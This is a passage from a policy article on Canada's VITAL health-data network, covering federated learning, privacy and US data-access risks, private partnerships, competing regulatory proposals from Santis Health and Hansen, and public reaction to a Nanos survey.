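| Total | 4,000 | 750 |

The death rate is 750/4,000, or 18.75%, the same as the researcher would have found with all 4,000 records in one database, but no patient's record has left its province.

AI models can learn in a similar way. Each province gets a copy of the model, trains it on local records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. A central computer averages the changes and sends out an improved copy, and the process repeats many times.

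This protects privacy better than copying everyone's records to a central server, but it doesn't remove the risk. If a province has one patient with a rare disease, a count of one can reveal something about that person, so networks like this usually withhold very small counts. AI models can also memorise parts of their training data. VITAL will need to control access to the records and also check results and models before they leave a province.

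US authorities might be able to obtain health data even if a province controls them. The Government of Canada (2026) describes VITAL as "sovereign and secure", but neither its announcement nor the one from Unity Health Toronto names the companies whose servers hold the data. If a province stored the data on an American company's cloud, a US court could order that company to hand them over. Removing patients' names would make the data much less useful to an investigator looking for one person.

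VITAL plans partnerships with the private sector, so an American company might one day train a model on Canadian patients' data through the network and sell it in the United States. The records would stay in Canada, and the training might happen there too, but many of the 80% would probably still object to such a resale, as Anderson Chuck of CIHI did. VITAL could address this by requiring partners to share revenue or to offer the finished tool to Canadian hospitals at a lower price.

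There are still good reasons to build VITAL. Its Ontario part grew out of GEMINI, a hospital data network that has contributed to more than 190 research studies since 2014. Fewer than 5% of Canadian cancer patients take part in clinical trials, though about 70% say they would like to, and VITAL is meant to help hospitals find and enrol them. It also includes a separate platform that Indigenous health organisations govern themselves. At least seven more provinces and territories have expressed interest in joining. The new money brings VITAL's total funding to more than $210 million.

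### Faster adoption or rules first?

Santis Health thinks the federal strategy is too slow. It wants a clear commitment that companies will get access to CIHI's and VITAL's data, and thinks the public investment in both will otherwise be wasted. It also wants the government to publish draft rules soon. It considers the prospect of unknown regulation "in many ways, worse than no regulation at all", because hospitals and companies won't invest in tools that a future law might forbid.

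The request for early clarity is sensible, and people who want strict rules could support it too. Santis also suggests that a new federal fund could pay the major software vendors directly to make their systems exchange data more easily, which is harder to defend. Since the largest hospital vendors are American, much of that money could go to American companies for work that Bill S-5 would require of them anyway. Paying hospitals and clinics for their share of the work would make more sense.

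The Canadian Medical Association wants strong guardrails on AI in health care. The current rules are weakest for the many people who use AI to diagnose or treat themselves. A company can generally keep a chatbot outside the device rules by not presenting it as a medical product, and these users have no doctor to catch its mistakes. *The Delicate Balance of Generative AI in Patient-Facing Healthcare*, a Canadian Science Policy Centre editorial, proposes certifying AI tools that patients use directly. Certifiers would check whether a tool sends data outside Canada and whether its maker uses the data to train AI. A label with that information would let people who object to US-based tools avoid them, at least when they choose the tool themselves.

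In *Before Canada Scales Health AI Infrastructure*, Hansen (2026), the chief science officer of Holistic Research Canada, calls for rules on the use of linked health data before the government expands projects like VITAL. Hansen argues that privacy rules should no longer depend only on whether data identify someone. A single blood test reveals little, but when it is linked to years of prescriptions, specialists' notes, readings from a watch and an AI summary, the result is closer to a person's life story, which others can search and reuse in ways the patient never expected. Hansen proposes treating such a record like a research subject, with the same kind of ethical review, and letting patients see how others use it and opt out through provincial health websites.

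Bill C-36 does have this gap, because it stops applying once data are anonymous, however much they reveal about a group of patients. But a law would need to specify how much linking turns a file into a life story, and Hansen doesn't. If poorer or non-white patients opted out more often, which is plausible given their lower trust in some surveys, AI trained on the remaining records could work less well for them.

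Santis and Hansen disagree less about timing than their positions suggest, because Santis also wants "rules of the road" for access to the data as soon as possible. They differ mainly over what should happen if the rules are late. Hansen's caution is more persuasive for linked records than for simpler tools. Nobody can reliably withdraw data from a model that a company has already trained and sold, but a clinic can quickly stop using an AI scribe if the rules change.

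### Responses to the survey

No federal or provincial minister appears to have responded publicly to the survey since its release on 1 October. The federal government had published the strategy and introduced all three bills before Nanos began interviewing.

That makes the 86% figure harder to interpret. Some people who wanted Ottawa "to do more" may have known about Bill C-36 and found it too weak, while others may never have heard of it and might be satisfied if it passed. The second group is probably much larger, because few people follow a privacy bill that the Commons has barely debated.
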